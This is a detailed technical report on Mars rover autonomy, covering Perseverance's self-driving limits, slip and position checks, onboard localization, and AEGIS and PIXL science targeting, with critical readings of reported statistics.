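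The tilt and clearance limits that the rover landed with turned out to be too strict. Engineers had based the 16-degree tilt limit on the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand dunes. They raised it to 20 degrees in April 2024 and reduced the belly clearance after confirming that the rover didn't need the extra five centimetres. In August the rover began its climb towards the crater rim, and its first two uphill drives ended in "no path" faults again. The team ran thousands of simulated drives before raising the tilt limit to 24 degrees. The faults then stopped, although some drives still ended early because the wheels slipped.

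Throughout these changes, the team kept the rover's maximum tilt at 25 degrees. The rover checks its measured tilt eight times a second and stops if it exceeds this maximum, whatever path ENav has chosen. The planning limit had started nine degrees below the maximum and was now one degree below it. The rover could go to more places, but an error in predicting tilt was more likely to end a drive.

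### From Sojourner to a second computer

Sojourner had to stop every 13 centimetres to assess the way ahead, and judged it from 20 measured points. Spirit and Opportunity could drive up to half a metre between stops, as JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) describes. Rankin and colleagues compare the four generations:

| | Sojourner | Spirit and Opportunity | Curiosity | Perseverance |
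|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 1997 | 2004 | 2012 | 2021 |
| Processor speed (MHz) | 2 | 20 | 133 | 133, in two computers |
| Stereo pixels processed per step | 20 | 10,000–50,000 | 40,000–200,000 | 240,000–1,200,000 |
| AutoNav pause per step | Unknown | About 2 minutes | About 2 minutes | Usually none, unless steering |

Perseverance has the same model of main processor as Curiosity, but it also has a second computer for processing images, with a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular calculation. This second computer matches stereo images and runs visual odometry in milliseconds, so the main computer can plan the next metre while the wheels are turning. The rover's autonomous speed therefore depends mainly on its wheel motors, which can drive it at 4.2 centimetres a second at most.

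That removed the main reason for preferring directed driving. On earlier rovers, autonomous driving could be four to ten times slower overall, according to Rankin and colleagues. On Perseverance, fully autonomous driving has averaged 93 metres an hour, against 82 for paths sent from Earth. Planners probably keep many of the short, careful moves for themselves, so the software may not be faster on the same terrain, but choosing AutoNav no longer means a slower drive.

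### What "90 per cent autonomous" counts

Perseverance has four drive modes. Maimone and colleagues give the distance covered in each up to sol 1710, 11 December 2025.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance (m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Chooses its own path around mapped hazards and keep-out zones | 31,857 | 75.28% |
| UNGUARDED | Follows the path sent from Earth and ignores any map it makes | 9,911 | 23.42% |
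| GUARDED | Follows the path sent from Earth but stops if its map shows an obstacle | 257 | 0.61% |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers around keep-out zones only | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to 99.31 per cent, which leaves about 290 metres unaccounted for. The same paper also describes over 90 per cent of the driving as autonomous, which is more puzzling because the rover chose its path for only 75 per cent.

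Verma and colleagues explain the higher number in their account of the extended mission. They count AVOID_ALL, GUARDED and also those UNGUARDED drives on which the rover mapped the terrain. Up to sol 1265 that came to

75.08 + 0.61 + 15.31 = 91.0 per cent.

On the remaining 15.31 per cent, the rover made a map but didn't use it to steer or stop, because planners had chosen the path. The map was still useful because AutoNav needs one before it can take over. On 12 September 2021, for instance, Perseverance drove eight metres to build its first map and then 167 metres under AutoNav.

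An earlier paper, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023), reports that AutoNav "evaluated" 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. That is about 15.6 kilometres. The previous record, set by Opportunity, was 2.4 kilometres. The word "evaluated" fits the broad count, which includes driving where the software examined the terrain but did not choose the route. JPL used similar wording in October 2026, when it compared more than 90 per cent for Perseverance with about 5 per cent for Spirit and Opportunity.

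The 75 per cent figure is the right one for measuring who decided the route, and it is still twelve times the 6.2 per cent that IEEE Spectrum gives for Curiosity.

### Long drives and dense rocks

In March and April 2022, the team put driving ahead of nearly everything else to reach an ancient river delta. Perseverance covered 5,063 metres in 31 sols, 94.8 per cent of it on paths chosen by AutoNav. In the last three sols, the rover set a record by driving 699.9 metres "without human review", a phrase that needs explaining.

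Planners sent new commands on each of those sols without knowing the result of the previous drive, because the rover's data were reaching Earth after the planning shift. According to Rankin and colleagues, the planners repeated the earlier drive commands and added waypoints at the end. A variable stored on board recorded which leg the rover had reached, so the rover could skip the parts it had finished. When the planners wrote the third sol's commands, they had seen the outcome of the first drive but not the second, so they didn't know where along the route the rover was.

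That record came on fairly flat terrain. In summer 2023 the rover drove 759 metres to cross Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field 520 metres wide in a straight line. Much of the extra distance came from steering around rocks that orbital images had not shown. The crossing took six sols of autonomous driving, not counting sols spent on science. Tyler Del Sesto, who had worked on the software for seven years, told JPL that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more sols. The estimate comes from one of the software's developers, and no older rover has tried the same field, but it fits what Otsu and colleagues found about GESTALT among dense rocks.

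On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, farther than any rover had driven in one sol, and chose its own path for 403 of them. It set the record mainly by driving for longer rather than faster. At the rover's average autonomous rate, that distance takes nearly four and a half hours, whereas planners in the 2022 campaign never had more than four and a quarter hours for driving in a sol. The team gained time by starting as soon as the motors were warm and by accounting for the slope of the terrain when calculating how late the rover could drive before the Sun entered its cameras' view.

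Perseverance drove 91 metres on 11 October 2026, bringing its total to 45.22 kilometres and breaking Opportunity's record of 45.16 kilometres for the longest distance driven on another world, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Perseverance took five and a half years to cover that distance, compared with almost fifteen for Opportunity.

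### Autonomy, hardware and mission strategy

JPL gives much of the credit for the distance record to self-driving. Maimone and colleagues attribute the rover's fast progress partly to the extra computing power behind AutoNav and partly to a mission that allows long drives between sampling sites.

Mission strategy had a large effect on how far Perseverance drove. In its first 13 months the rover covered 4,928 metres, less than in the 31 sols of the 2022 campaign that followed. The team spent some of the early period testing the rover and its helicopter, but the vehicle was the same. For the campaign, the team cut back science, did no work with the arm and often cancelled midday radio contacts. Even so, Rankin and colleagues list autonomous driving over several sols first among the reasons for the extra driving time, ahead of the cut in science.

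The planners also chose a route that suited the software. The direct route to the delta was 2.4 kilometres but crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where they expected the rover to drive less than 50 metres on many sols. They took a 4.8-kilometre detour instead, where AutoNav could drive 200 to 250 metres a sol. At 225 metres a sol, the detour takes about 21 driving sols, while the direct route at 50 metres a sol would take 48.

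Each rover's best 31 sols give a better idea of what the technology added, because a team probably set its record when it wanted to drive. Opportunity's best was 1,906 metres, Curiosity's was 1,553 and Perseverance's was 5,063. Perseverance went about three times as far as the other two, though the difference includes the effects of the wheels and the landscape as well as the software and computers.

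The two months of human steering in 2024 come closest to isolating the effect of how the path is chosen, because the hardware did not change. Drives in that period were on average a third as long as AutoNav drives. This difference probably overstates the effect of the software, because the terrain was also harder.

The rover could not have driven these distances with the same software on the older computers. At the speed of Curiosity's AutoNav, the record drive of June 2025 would have taken more than 20 hours. Faster image processing alone would not have been enough, because GESTALT would often have found no path among Jezero's rocks. The second computer probably changed daily practice the most, since rovers had been able to find their own way for years, but too slowly to be worth using on terrain that planners could see.

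Sunlight now often limits Perseverance's long drives. Mark Maimone, deputy chief of the rover's robotic operations team, said in October 2026 that glare in the navigation cameras forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon when it is heading towards the Sun. Software that could handle the glare would let it drive later in the day.

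## Making a rover stop when it slips or loses its position

AutoNav assesses terrain by its shape, so it can choose a path over loose sand that looks flat and safe. The rover can detect the sand only by driving on it. Mission teams therefore also program the rover to compare its actual progress with the progress it was commanded to make. If the two differ too much, it stops driving and waits for instructions from Earth, which is a much milder response than entering safe mode.

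### Measuring slip

Slip is the share of the commanded motion that the rover fails to achieve:

slip = 1 − distance moved ÷ distance commanded.

In June 2005, engineers told Opportunity to drive two arcs of 25 centimetres each and set a slip limit of 30 per cent. Mars Daily reports that the rover moved only 17.1 centimetres on the first arc. Its slip was about 32 per cent (1 − 17.1 ÷ 25), so it did not attempt the second. Slip can exceed 100 per cent. Spirit once measured 125 per cent on a slope of more than 25 degrees, meaning it slid back 25 centimetres for every metre its wheels drove uphill.

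The Mars Exploration Rovers measure slip with visual odometry, because counting wheel turns can't distinguish a rolling wheel from one spinning in sand. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, describes the method. The software picks out distinctive points in a pair of stereo images and calculates where each one lies. The rover then moves, usually by no more than 75 centimetres, and takes a second pair. The software uses the wheel turns to estimate where the same points should appear in the new images, finds them, and calculates their new positions. It discards points that don't fit with the rest, then finds the rover motion that best accounts for the shifts in the remaining points.

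Visual odometry sometimes produces no motion estimate, because the software finds too few points or its calculation does not converge. The rover then keeps the estimate from its wheels. In roughly the first 400 sols of each mission, visual odometry succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts on Spirit and 95 per cent on Opportunity.

Wrong position estimates were rarer but harder to catch. On sol 235, Opportunity's cameras were facing two small rocks and the rover's shadow, and the software found most of its points to track on the shadow. The shadow moved with the rover, so the resulting position was wrong. Planners have since had to consider where the shadow will fall. A February 2005 software version also let them set limits on plausible motion, and the rover would reject any measurement outside those limits.

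### Fifty metres of spinning wheels

On the smooth plains Opportunity was crossing, planners rarely used visual odometry because each measurement took the computer about three minutes. On 26 April 2005, sol 446, they sent the rover on a 90-metre drive without it. After nearly 40 metres, the wheels began to slip in a sand ripple about a third of a metre tall (JPL, *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*). No onboard check compared the wheel turns with the rover's progress, so the wheels kept turning for the remaining 50 metres of the planned drive. The rover stopped only when it sensed that it had failed to complete a turn at the end of the drive. By then its wheels were more than 10 centimetres deep in the sand (JPL, *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'*, 2005).

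The team used visual odometry to get the rover out. They commanded two metres of driving at a time, and the rover measured how far it had actually moved. If it had barely moved, it tried again. If it had clearly moved, or if the measurement failed, it stopped so that the team could check. The sand had few features for the software to follow, so the team aimed the cameras at the rover's wheel tracks. For about 20 sols the rover advanced by millimetres, with slip between 98.9 and 99.5 per cent. On sol 484 the measurement failed three times because the rover had moved too far for the software to match the images. This ended the drive, and the rover was free after 39 sols.

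Afterwards, planners let Opportunity drive at most five metres over sand before a slip check, a 20-centimetre step measured with visual odometry. Spirit's planners had devised the check after a rock jammed one of that rover's wheels. Measuring every step was safer but slowed the rovers to about 10 metres an hour. Slip checks let them cover most of a drive at full speed and limited how far the wheels could dig in before the rover detected the slip.

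In October 2005 the slip check stopped Opportunity five metres into a planned 45-metre drive. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that slip had reached 44.5 per cent, above the limit of 40, and that the rover drove back to bedrock two sols later. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies estimate that such a stop loses one sol, whereas getting trapped at Purgatory lost 39. At those rates, the check could raise 38 false alarms for every real trap it caught without losing more time than it saved, even ignoring the chance that a trapped rover never gets out.

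### Higher limits on the crater wall

Perseverance uses visual odometry for more than 99 per cent of its driving, because its second computer does the work in milliseconds. Its planners no longer have to ration the measurements, but they still have to decide how much slip to accept. The distance the wheels must turn for each metre of progress is

1 ÷ (1 − slip),

which gives 2.5 metres at 60 per cent slip, 5 metres at 80 per cent and almost 17 metres at 94 per cent.

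AutoNav's usual slip limit was 60 per cent. In August and September 2024, as the rover began climbing towards the rim of Jezero Crater, excessive slip ended four drives out of five early. The team wanted a higher limit, but Verma and colleagues explain that AutoNav also needs a slip forecast to judge whether a path is safe. An onboard table gives the expected slip at each tilt. When the predicted slip is higher, each wheel might end up anywhere within a larger area, so the software has to check more ground for hazards.

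The team therefore stored several tables, based on data from Curiosity and Perseverance. Once the rover is on uniform terrain, they choose the table that best fits the slip measured there. If that table predicts more slip, they can raise the limit at which the rover stops to as much as 80 per cent slip, and the rover's path planning also allows for more slip.

They first used these tables on Summerland Trail, a slope of loose dust and sand that the rover climbed between 28 September and 21 October 2024. Planners had expected an easy climb because the ground looked like terrain that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. On several days the rover covered only about half the distance it would have on firmer ground, and once only 20 per cent of its planned route, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Looks Back While Climbing Slippery Slope* (2024). Many drives ended early despite the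 higher limits.

On 3 October the planners began testing other ways up. They had the rover drive backwards, drive across the slope, and keep to the northern edge, where rocks showed through the sand. All three improved traction, and the northern edge helped most. Raising the limit further would only have let the wheels spin longer on the original route.

At a nearby site called Midtoya, scientists wanted the rover to reach an area of bedrock, but slip exceeded 94 per cent on slopes of around 20 degrees. They gave up on the bedrock and sent the rover elsewhere.

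### An exception for bland ground

Near the top of the climb, slip returned to manageable levels, but visual odometry began to fail. Maimone and colleagues describe a 75-metre stretch so featureless that the software regularly found nothing to track. The rover crossed it in three drives between 25 November and 3 December 2024, and the failures cut the first two short. The second drive, on sol 1342, ended after 21 failures in 50 metres.

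Visual odometry has worked in 99.83 per cent of attempts over the whole mission. Of the about 81 failures up to December 2025, 34 (42 per cent) happened on the 75-metre stretch. That is one failure every 2.2 metres, compared with about one every 900 metres on the rest of the route. The high overall success rate was little help in predicting how the software would perform on this kind of ground.

The standard rule stops the rover after visual odometry fails repeatedly. These failures don't necessarily mean that the rover is slipping, but it could be digging itself in undetected. For the third drive, on sol 1347, planners disabled that rule and wrote their own slip check into the commands, so visual odometry had to succeed only once every 20 metres.

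They chose 20 metres because, according to the mechanical design specifications, the rover can still free itself after turning its wheels that far without moving forward. The ground had also proved firm on the previous drives, so the wheels were unlikely to sink. Under the test for delegation, the firm ground made a harmful mistake less likely, and the 20-metre limit reduced the harm a mistake could do. Escape could still be slow, as it was when Opportunity took 39 sols to free itself from Purgatory.

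Visual odometry failures continued for the first 26 metres of the drive, but at least one measurement must have succeeded, since the rover was able to go on. Beyond 26 metres, the terrain had enough features for visual odometry to work normally. The planners had evidence that the ground was firm, which the standard rule did not take into account, so they relaxed the rule for one drive but still limited how far the rover could go without a measurement.

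### Finding the rover on a map

Even when visual odometry works, small errors add up. On long drives the rover's position estimate can be off by up to 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). That uncertainty can leave AutoNav with no safe path between keep-out zones, as it did on sol 385. Mapping specialists on Earth then have to locate the rover by matching its pictures with images from orbit, which can take a day or more.

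Global localization, described in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026), lets the rover match its own images to an orbital map. At the end of a drive, the rover finds its heading from the Sun and takes five pairs of stereo images covering 360 degrees. Software turns the images into a view from above and a height map, then slides both across the stored orbital map to find the best match. The difference between the matched position and the rover's old estimate is the correction.

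The team tested the method on images from 264 earlier stops. Compared with the positions human specialists had found, it had an accuracy of 36 centimetres, and 99 per cent of its results were within 93 centimetres. JPL announced that the method locates the rover to within about 25 centimetres, but that figure is closer to the most common error than to an upper bound.

The calculation would take hours on the rover's main computers, so the team runs it on a commercial smartphone processor that Perseverance carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor finishes it in minutes but has no protection against radiation.

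In January 2025 the team tested the whole process without letting the rover use the result. To guard against memory errors, the rover had to run the calculation twice and get identical answers. The answers differed by one millimetre, so the rover rejected them.

Further tests showed that radiation had probably weakened some of the processor's memory cells, which could no longer reliably hold a 1 and dropped to 0 within seconds. Maimone and colleagues count at least 46 such bits. Individual tests in June and July 2025 found between 15 and 27, which may explain why JPL's announcement mentions only about 25.

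Engineers wrote a program that occupies the blocks of memory containing known weak bits, so that the localization software cannot use them. This worked in tests, but new weak bits kept appearing, so the team also relaxed the requirement for identical answers. Two runs now count as matching if their positions and their uncertainty estimates each agree to within 10 centimetres.

The looser rule is reasonable because most of the memory holds the brightness of individual pixels, and one wrong pixel hardly affects the match. Nash and colleagues found that memory errors typically shift the result by less than a centimetre. The orbital map the rover used had pixels 50 centimetres across, five times the tolerance. One of the rover's radiation-hardened main computers compares the answers, so the comparison does not depend on the unreliable processor.

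Running the same program twice on the same images can miss an error such as confusing one patch of ground with another, because both runs would probably give the same wrong position. The rover therefore also rejects any match with low confidence scores and any correction larger than a set maximum.

The rover first used a result to update its position on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The first attempt failed because an image file was corrupted, but the next two gave identical answers. The correction moved the rover's estimated position by 1.27 metres and cut the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5. If the software had widened each keep-out zone by the full uncertainty, two zones 15 metres apart would have overlapped before the correction but left a 12-metre gap for the rover to drive through afterwards.

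On 16 February, after a 36-metre drive that people had planned, two runs agreed at the first attempt and corrected the position by 35 centimetres. The rover still needs a stored map of the area, and the one on board for these tests covered only about a square kilometre, so JPL's statement that the rover could now drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home" goes too far. Both drives showed that the correction works, but they were much shorter than the 411.7 metres the rover had already covered in a single sol without global localization, so they did not yet show how much farther the correction will let it go.

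### When a vehicle cannot stop and wait

Ten months before Perseverance reached its bland stretch, similar terrain ended Ingenuity's flights. The helicopter measured its motion by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Its designers built this system for pebbly, flat terrain and at most five flights. By its 70th flight, the helicopter was over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples, and navigation was "starting to struggle", the helicopter's chief engineer, Travis Brown, told SpaceNews. Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, five times the speed it was designed for, but appeared undamaged.

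Controllers then ordered Ingenuity to make a short vertical hop to find out where it was. On 18 January 2024 the helicopter climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). The helicopter hit the ground with a high sideways speed. In the investigators' most likely scenario, the impact on the slope made it pitch and roll so sharply that all four rotor blades snapped. They had little data from the final moments and could not rule out that fatigue, or unseen damage from Flight 71, had broken the blades just before touchdown.

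When Perseverance lost its visual measurements, it could stop and wait for people to work out what to do. Ingenuity could end a flight only by landing, and to land safely it needed the speed measurements it had just lost.

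## Letting a rover choose rocks to measure

Much of a rover's idle time comes after a drive, when scientists have not yet seen the new place and can't choose rocks for it to measure. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), JPL software that runs on board the rover, can choose targets for its laser spectrometer, which vaporizes a speck of rock and identifies the elements in it from the light of the glowing gas. Curiosity's spectrometer is called ChemCam, and Perseverance carries its successor, SuperCam.

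Aiming matters because ChemCam's laser hits a spot only about half a millimetre wide from up to seven metres away. Before AEGIS, Curiosity's team sometimes had the rover fire at a preset angle after a drive and measure whatever lay there. "Half the time it would just hit soil," Raymond Francis, the lead system engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity, said in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017).

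### From a photograph to a laser shot

*Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2014) describes how a rover finds rocks to measure. The rover takes a stereo image with its navigation camera, in a direction that people chose beforehand. A program called Rockster then finds lines where the brightness changes sharply, breaks them into fragments, joins fragments whose ends are close together, and keeps the closed outlines. Most outlines enclose rocks, though some enclose small craters or patches of soil. Engineers usually set Rockster to report fewer false rocks, even though it then misses some real ones, because each false target can waste a measurement.

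AEGIS next calculates the properties of each outlined object, including its average brightness, size, shape and distance. It measures brightness from the image alone, so a rock in shadow seems darker than it is. The software discards objects that are too small or out of the laser's range, and ranks the rest by a weighted sum:

score = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ.

Each x is the value of one property. The factor α is +1 if scientists prefer high values and −1 if they prefer low ones. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the property matters. Scientists can change these settings and the filters for each run. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, call the full collection of settings a scene profile.

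The laser could damage the rover, and sunlight entering the telescope could damage the instrument. AEGIS therefore rules out targets on or near the rover and targets too close to the Sun. On Perseverance, it calculates the danger area from the actual position of the arm and suspension, and it drops a chosen target if the rover drives or moves its arm before firing. The rover's ordinary flight software repeats the checks and can refuse an unsafe command (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*). As of May 2026, AEGIS had never triggered those protections on Perseverance, according to JPL's project page for AEGIS.

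The rover then points the instrument and fires at a series of points on the chosen rock. On Curiosity, the steps before the first shot take four to eight minutes, as Francis, Estlin and colleagues reported in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover’s ChemCam Instrument*.

### One scene, two profiles

Suppose Rockster outlines five objects. The values below are invented, with brightness and size scaled from 0 to 1. Profile 1 favours bright rocks and gives some weight to size:

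score = 1.0 × brightness + 0.3 × size.

Profile 2 favours large, dark rocks, so the sign of the brightness term changes:

score = −1.0 × brightness + 0.5 × size.

| Object | Distance (m) | Brightness | Size | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale slab | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | **1.05** | −0.65 |
| Dark boulder | 5 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.47 | **0.25** |
| Grey block | 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 | −0.25 |
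| White pebble | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Too small | Too small |
| Pale ledge | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Out of range | Out of range |

The rover measures the pale slab when it uses Profile 1 and the dark boulder when it uses Profile 2. Without the distance filter, the pale ledge would have had the highest score under Profile 1, at 1.19. The numbers in the table don't describe the rocks' composition, which the rover learns only after it measures them.

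### Correcting the aim at a chosen target

AEGIS also has a second mode, in which people choose the target and the software only corrects the aim. Scientists often want to measure mineral veins less than five millimetres wide. The rover's pointing is typically uncertain by about 2 milliradians, which at a distance of five metres comes to

0.002 × 5,000 mm = 10 mm,

so the laser can miss the vein altogether. The team would then have to try again on a later sol, or lose the vein if the rover drove away. With what the engineers call "pointing insurance", the rover first takes a close-up through ChemCam's own telescope. AEGIS finds the vein in that picture and centres the laser on it, which adds 90 to 100 seconds.

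The close-up covers a circle about ten centimetres across at that distance. If it contains several veins, the software still picks one, but it can't choose a different rock. Francis and Estlin write that the correction had improved the aim in every run by March 2018. But Curiosity's team seldom needed it. JPL counts 54 uses of AEGIS in about the first year, and only two were corrections.

### Earlier choices in orbit and on Mars

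NASA had already let a satellite choose some of its own observations. From 2004, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software on Earth Observing-1, searched the satellite's images for volcanic heat, floods and changes in ice. When it found something, it could take another look at the place instead of making a less important observation that people had planned. In that respect it had more authority than AEGIS. In May 2004 it detected heat from Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and imaged the volcano again within hours, without a command from the ground. The software went on to run routine observations until NASA retired the satellite in 2017.

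AEGIS's first task on Mars, from 2010, was to pick rocks for Opportunity's panoramic camera to photograph through 13 colour filters. The task could do little harm because it involved no laser, though a bad choice wasted some energy and data.

Curiosity's team gave AEGIS control in stages. After installing it in October 2015, they first had it process images and select targets, and only later let it point ChemCam and fire. The checks lasted until February 2016, partly because the team fitted them around the rover's other work. Scientists began using AEGIS routinely that May. Perseverance's team took a similar approach, testing AEGIS between March and May 2022 and then using it with standard settings until February 2023, when they became able to adjust them.

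### What "93 per cent" measured on Curiosity

*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) evaluates the system's first year of use. Over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving into new terrain, AEGIS selected the most desired material more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 per cent without intelligent targeting. Every observation returned usable chemical data.

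"Most desired" means the kind of material scientists had asked for, such as outcrop (bedrock still in the place where it formed). A choice therefore counted as correct if the target was that kind of material, even if a geologist would have preferred a different piece of outcrop nearby.

The comparison shows convincingly that the software can find what scientists request and that it beats pointing the laser blindly. It doesn't show whether AEGIS chooses as well as people do, because the 24 per cent baseline is for blind pointing. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI for Science in Space* that claiming a machine made a good scientific decision requires an explicit objective and a meaningful baseline. Blind pointing is a meaningful baseline for the hours after a drive, when scientists can't choose targets. To compare the software with scientists, the team would have to give scientists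 the same navigation images afterwards and ask them to pick targets without seeing the software's choice.

AEGIS kept its advantage over blind pointing after the first year. JPL reports that over roughly the first four years, AEGIS selected the preferred material in more than 86 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for blind pointing. It targeted rock or outcrop of any kind more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 40 per cent. Both figures for preferred material are lower than in the first year, probably because that material was scarcer along the later route.

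### Counting laser shots

Sources differ on how much AEGIS sped up ChemCam's work and on what was counted. redOrbit's *Curiosity is firing lasers on Mars* reports that laser firings rose from 256 to 327 per day. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023) gives the same figures as "collections per sol", and some news reports call them targets. JPL's project page gives 255 and 311 laser shots per sol and attributes them to Verma and colleagues' 2023 paper. The abstract of the 2017 evaluation says only that AEGIS "markedly increased the pace of data collection".

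The figure of 256 a day must count single laser shots, because Curiosity could not have measured 256 rocks a day. SuperCam typically fires 300 times at each target, so if Curiosity's ChemCam fires about as often, 256 shots a day would cover less than one target.

The size of the increase is less certain. The rise from 255 to 311 is 22 per cent, though JPL calls it 25, and the rise from 256 to 327 is 28 per cent. A rough check suggests that AEGIS could account for most of either. The first 54 uses fell within about 11 months, or some 320 sols. At one target per use and 300 shots per target, that comes to

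54 × 300 ÷ 320 ≈ 51 shots per sol,

compared with a reported rise of 56 or 71. Some runs measured two targets, which would bring the estimate closer. But both reported figures compare one period with another, and the rover's terrain and priorities may also have changed between them.

### Half the targets on a long drive

Francis and colleagues describe an 83-sol stretch in 2024 when AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 targets that Perseverance's SuperCam laser measured, and people chose the rest. The rover drove 2.44 kilometres between Bunsen Peak and Bright Angel in that time. The team included AEGIS in 45 of 48 plans, and in 12 of those it picked every target. AEGIS had selected 170 targets on Perseverance by September 2024 and 293 by May 2026, when its total on Curiosity was 596.

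Perseverance's default profile favours light-toned outcrop, because bedrock is usually paler than the loose soil around it. Where there is no outcrop, the software commonly picks a loose rock. If the loose rocks are few, small, dark or in shadow, it may choose a pale patch of soil between them. Soil isn't the target scientists asked for, but the measurement still has some value, because they sometimes measure soil deliberately.

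Sometimes AEGIS finds no acceptable target, and the rover doesn't fire. After one self-driven leg, Perseverance stopped on a slope with its camera tilted up towards the west and the Sun in the picture. AEGIS found few objects and rejected them all because it could not measure their distances reliably. For the rest of that drive campaign, the team aimed the camera away from the west.

The measurements can affect where the rover goes next. In one case the team learned from them that the rocks at a stop lacked the chemistry it was looking for, so it drove on without spending time on a sample. The target AEGIS chose on sol 910 gave the first detection at Jezero of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system, where hot water moved through rock.

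### Spending extra time on single grains

PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, can choose which points on a single rock to measure for longer. It usually scans a patch of five by seven millimetres overnight, stopping at 2,337 points for ten seconds each. Longer stops give clearer readings, but there isn't time for them at every point, and nobody knows in advance where the interesting grains are. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes software that decides after each reading whether to stay for another 30 seconds. It is typically allowed up to 45 extensions, or 22.5 minutes in a scan of about ten hours.

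Staying longer doubles the ratio of signal to noise, which grows with the square root of the measuring time:

√(40 s ÷ 10 s) = 2.

To decide, the software reduces each X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, most of which give the strength of the signal from one element. It compares this list, s, with a list of weights, w, that describes a mineral of interest. The rover stays if

(w · s) ÷ (|w| × |s|) > β.

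The left-hand side is close to 1 when the two patterns match and falls as they diverge. The team sets the threshold β. Because the formula divides by the lengths of both lists, the result depends on the mix of elements and not on the overall strength of the signal. The team used machine learning to derive the weights from scans that Perseverance made between sols 125 and 751, which scientists had already analysed on Earth.

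Lawson and colleagues then checked the rules on more than 13,300 points from sols 847 to 921.

| Rule | Points that deserved a longer stop | Of these, points that got one | Success rate | Other points that got one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium oxide | 128 | 126 | 98.4% | 19 |
| Phosphorus oxide | 58 | 54 | 93.1% | 22 |
| Titanium oxide | 29 | 25 | 86.2% | 31 |
| Carbonates | 556 | 68 | 12.2% | 85 |

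The carbonate rule performed poorly because PIXL cannot detect carbon directly. Scientists on Earth infer carbonates by comparing readings from the instrument's two detectors, but the onboard software receives only their sum. Of the 153 long stops this rule triggered, 85 were at points below the threshold. Even the correct stops achieved little, because carbonates were so common in these rocks that the extra time did not change their measured composition.

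The extra time was worthwhile for rare grains. It increased measuring time by as much as 300 per cent on phosphates and 263 per cent on spinels, a group of chromium- and titanium-bearing minerals. In a rock called Lake Helene, the spinels appeared to contain zinc and yttrium in the short readings, but neither was detectable in the longer ones. According to JPL, without the extra time scientists would see only a hint of something interesting and have to scan the rock again. Using the 22.5 minutes for ordinary readings would have enlarged the scan by about 6 per cent.

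The software uses its budget of extensions on a first-come, first-served basis, which caused PIXL to miss some of the rarest minerals. On sol 865 it had used all 45 extensions by point 1,254 of 2,581. In simulations, a rule for zirconium would have triggered later, at points 1,277, 1,526 and 2,044. Keeping a few extensions for the rarest minerals would have prevented these misses.

PIXL also doesn't report which rule prompted a long stop. The team identified the rule by running the same data through a copy of the software on Earth, which exactly reproduced the instrument's behaviour on Mars. People can reconstruct every decision when the rules are simple and fixed, even if the spacecraft sends no explanation.

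### Does the software find only what scientists expect?

A ranking profile describes what the people who wrote it already consider interesting, so it can rank an unusual rock low. In the worked example, Profile 1 puts the dark boulder last among the three eligible rocks, and would do so however unusual the boulder was. Perseverance has this problem in practice, because it favors pale outcrop over dark loose rock. PIXL's rules have a similar limit, because the team learned most of them from minerals that the rover had already encountered.

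Defenders of AEGIS reply that it uses time when the rover would otherwise measure nothing or fire its laser without choosing a target. *Space AI* (2025) describes it as "a safe, bounded extension of the science plan" and stresses that it doesn't replace geologists. Scientists see the results and decide what to do next, and they can return to a rock the software passed over if the rover is still there. Sometimes they also want the software to select only one type of rock. *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* recounts that Curiosity's scientists needed many measurements of the same type of rock to learn whether the chemistry of the Murray formation, a sequence of mudstone layers, had changed over time.

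On Curiosity, AEGIS has also selected targets with surprising compositions, including one with the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had measured until then and another unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron. Scientists followed up on both. Such surprises are plausible because the profile selects rocks by appearance, and rocks that look alike can differ in composition. But these finds don't show how many unusual rocks the software passed over, since nobody measured those.

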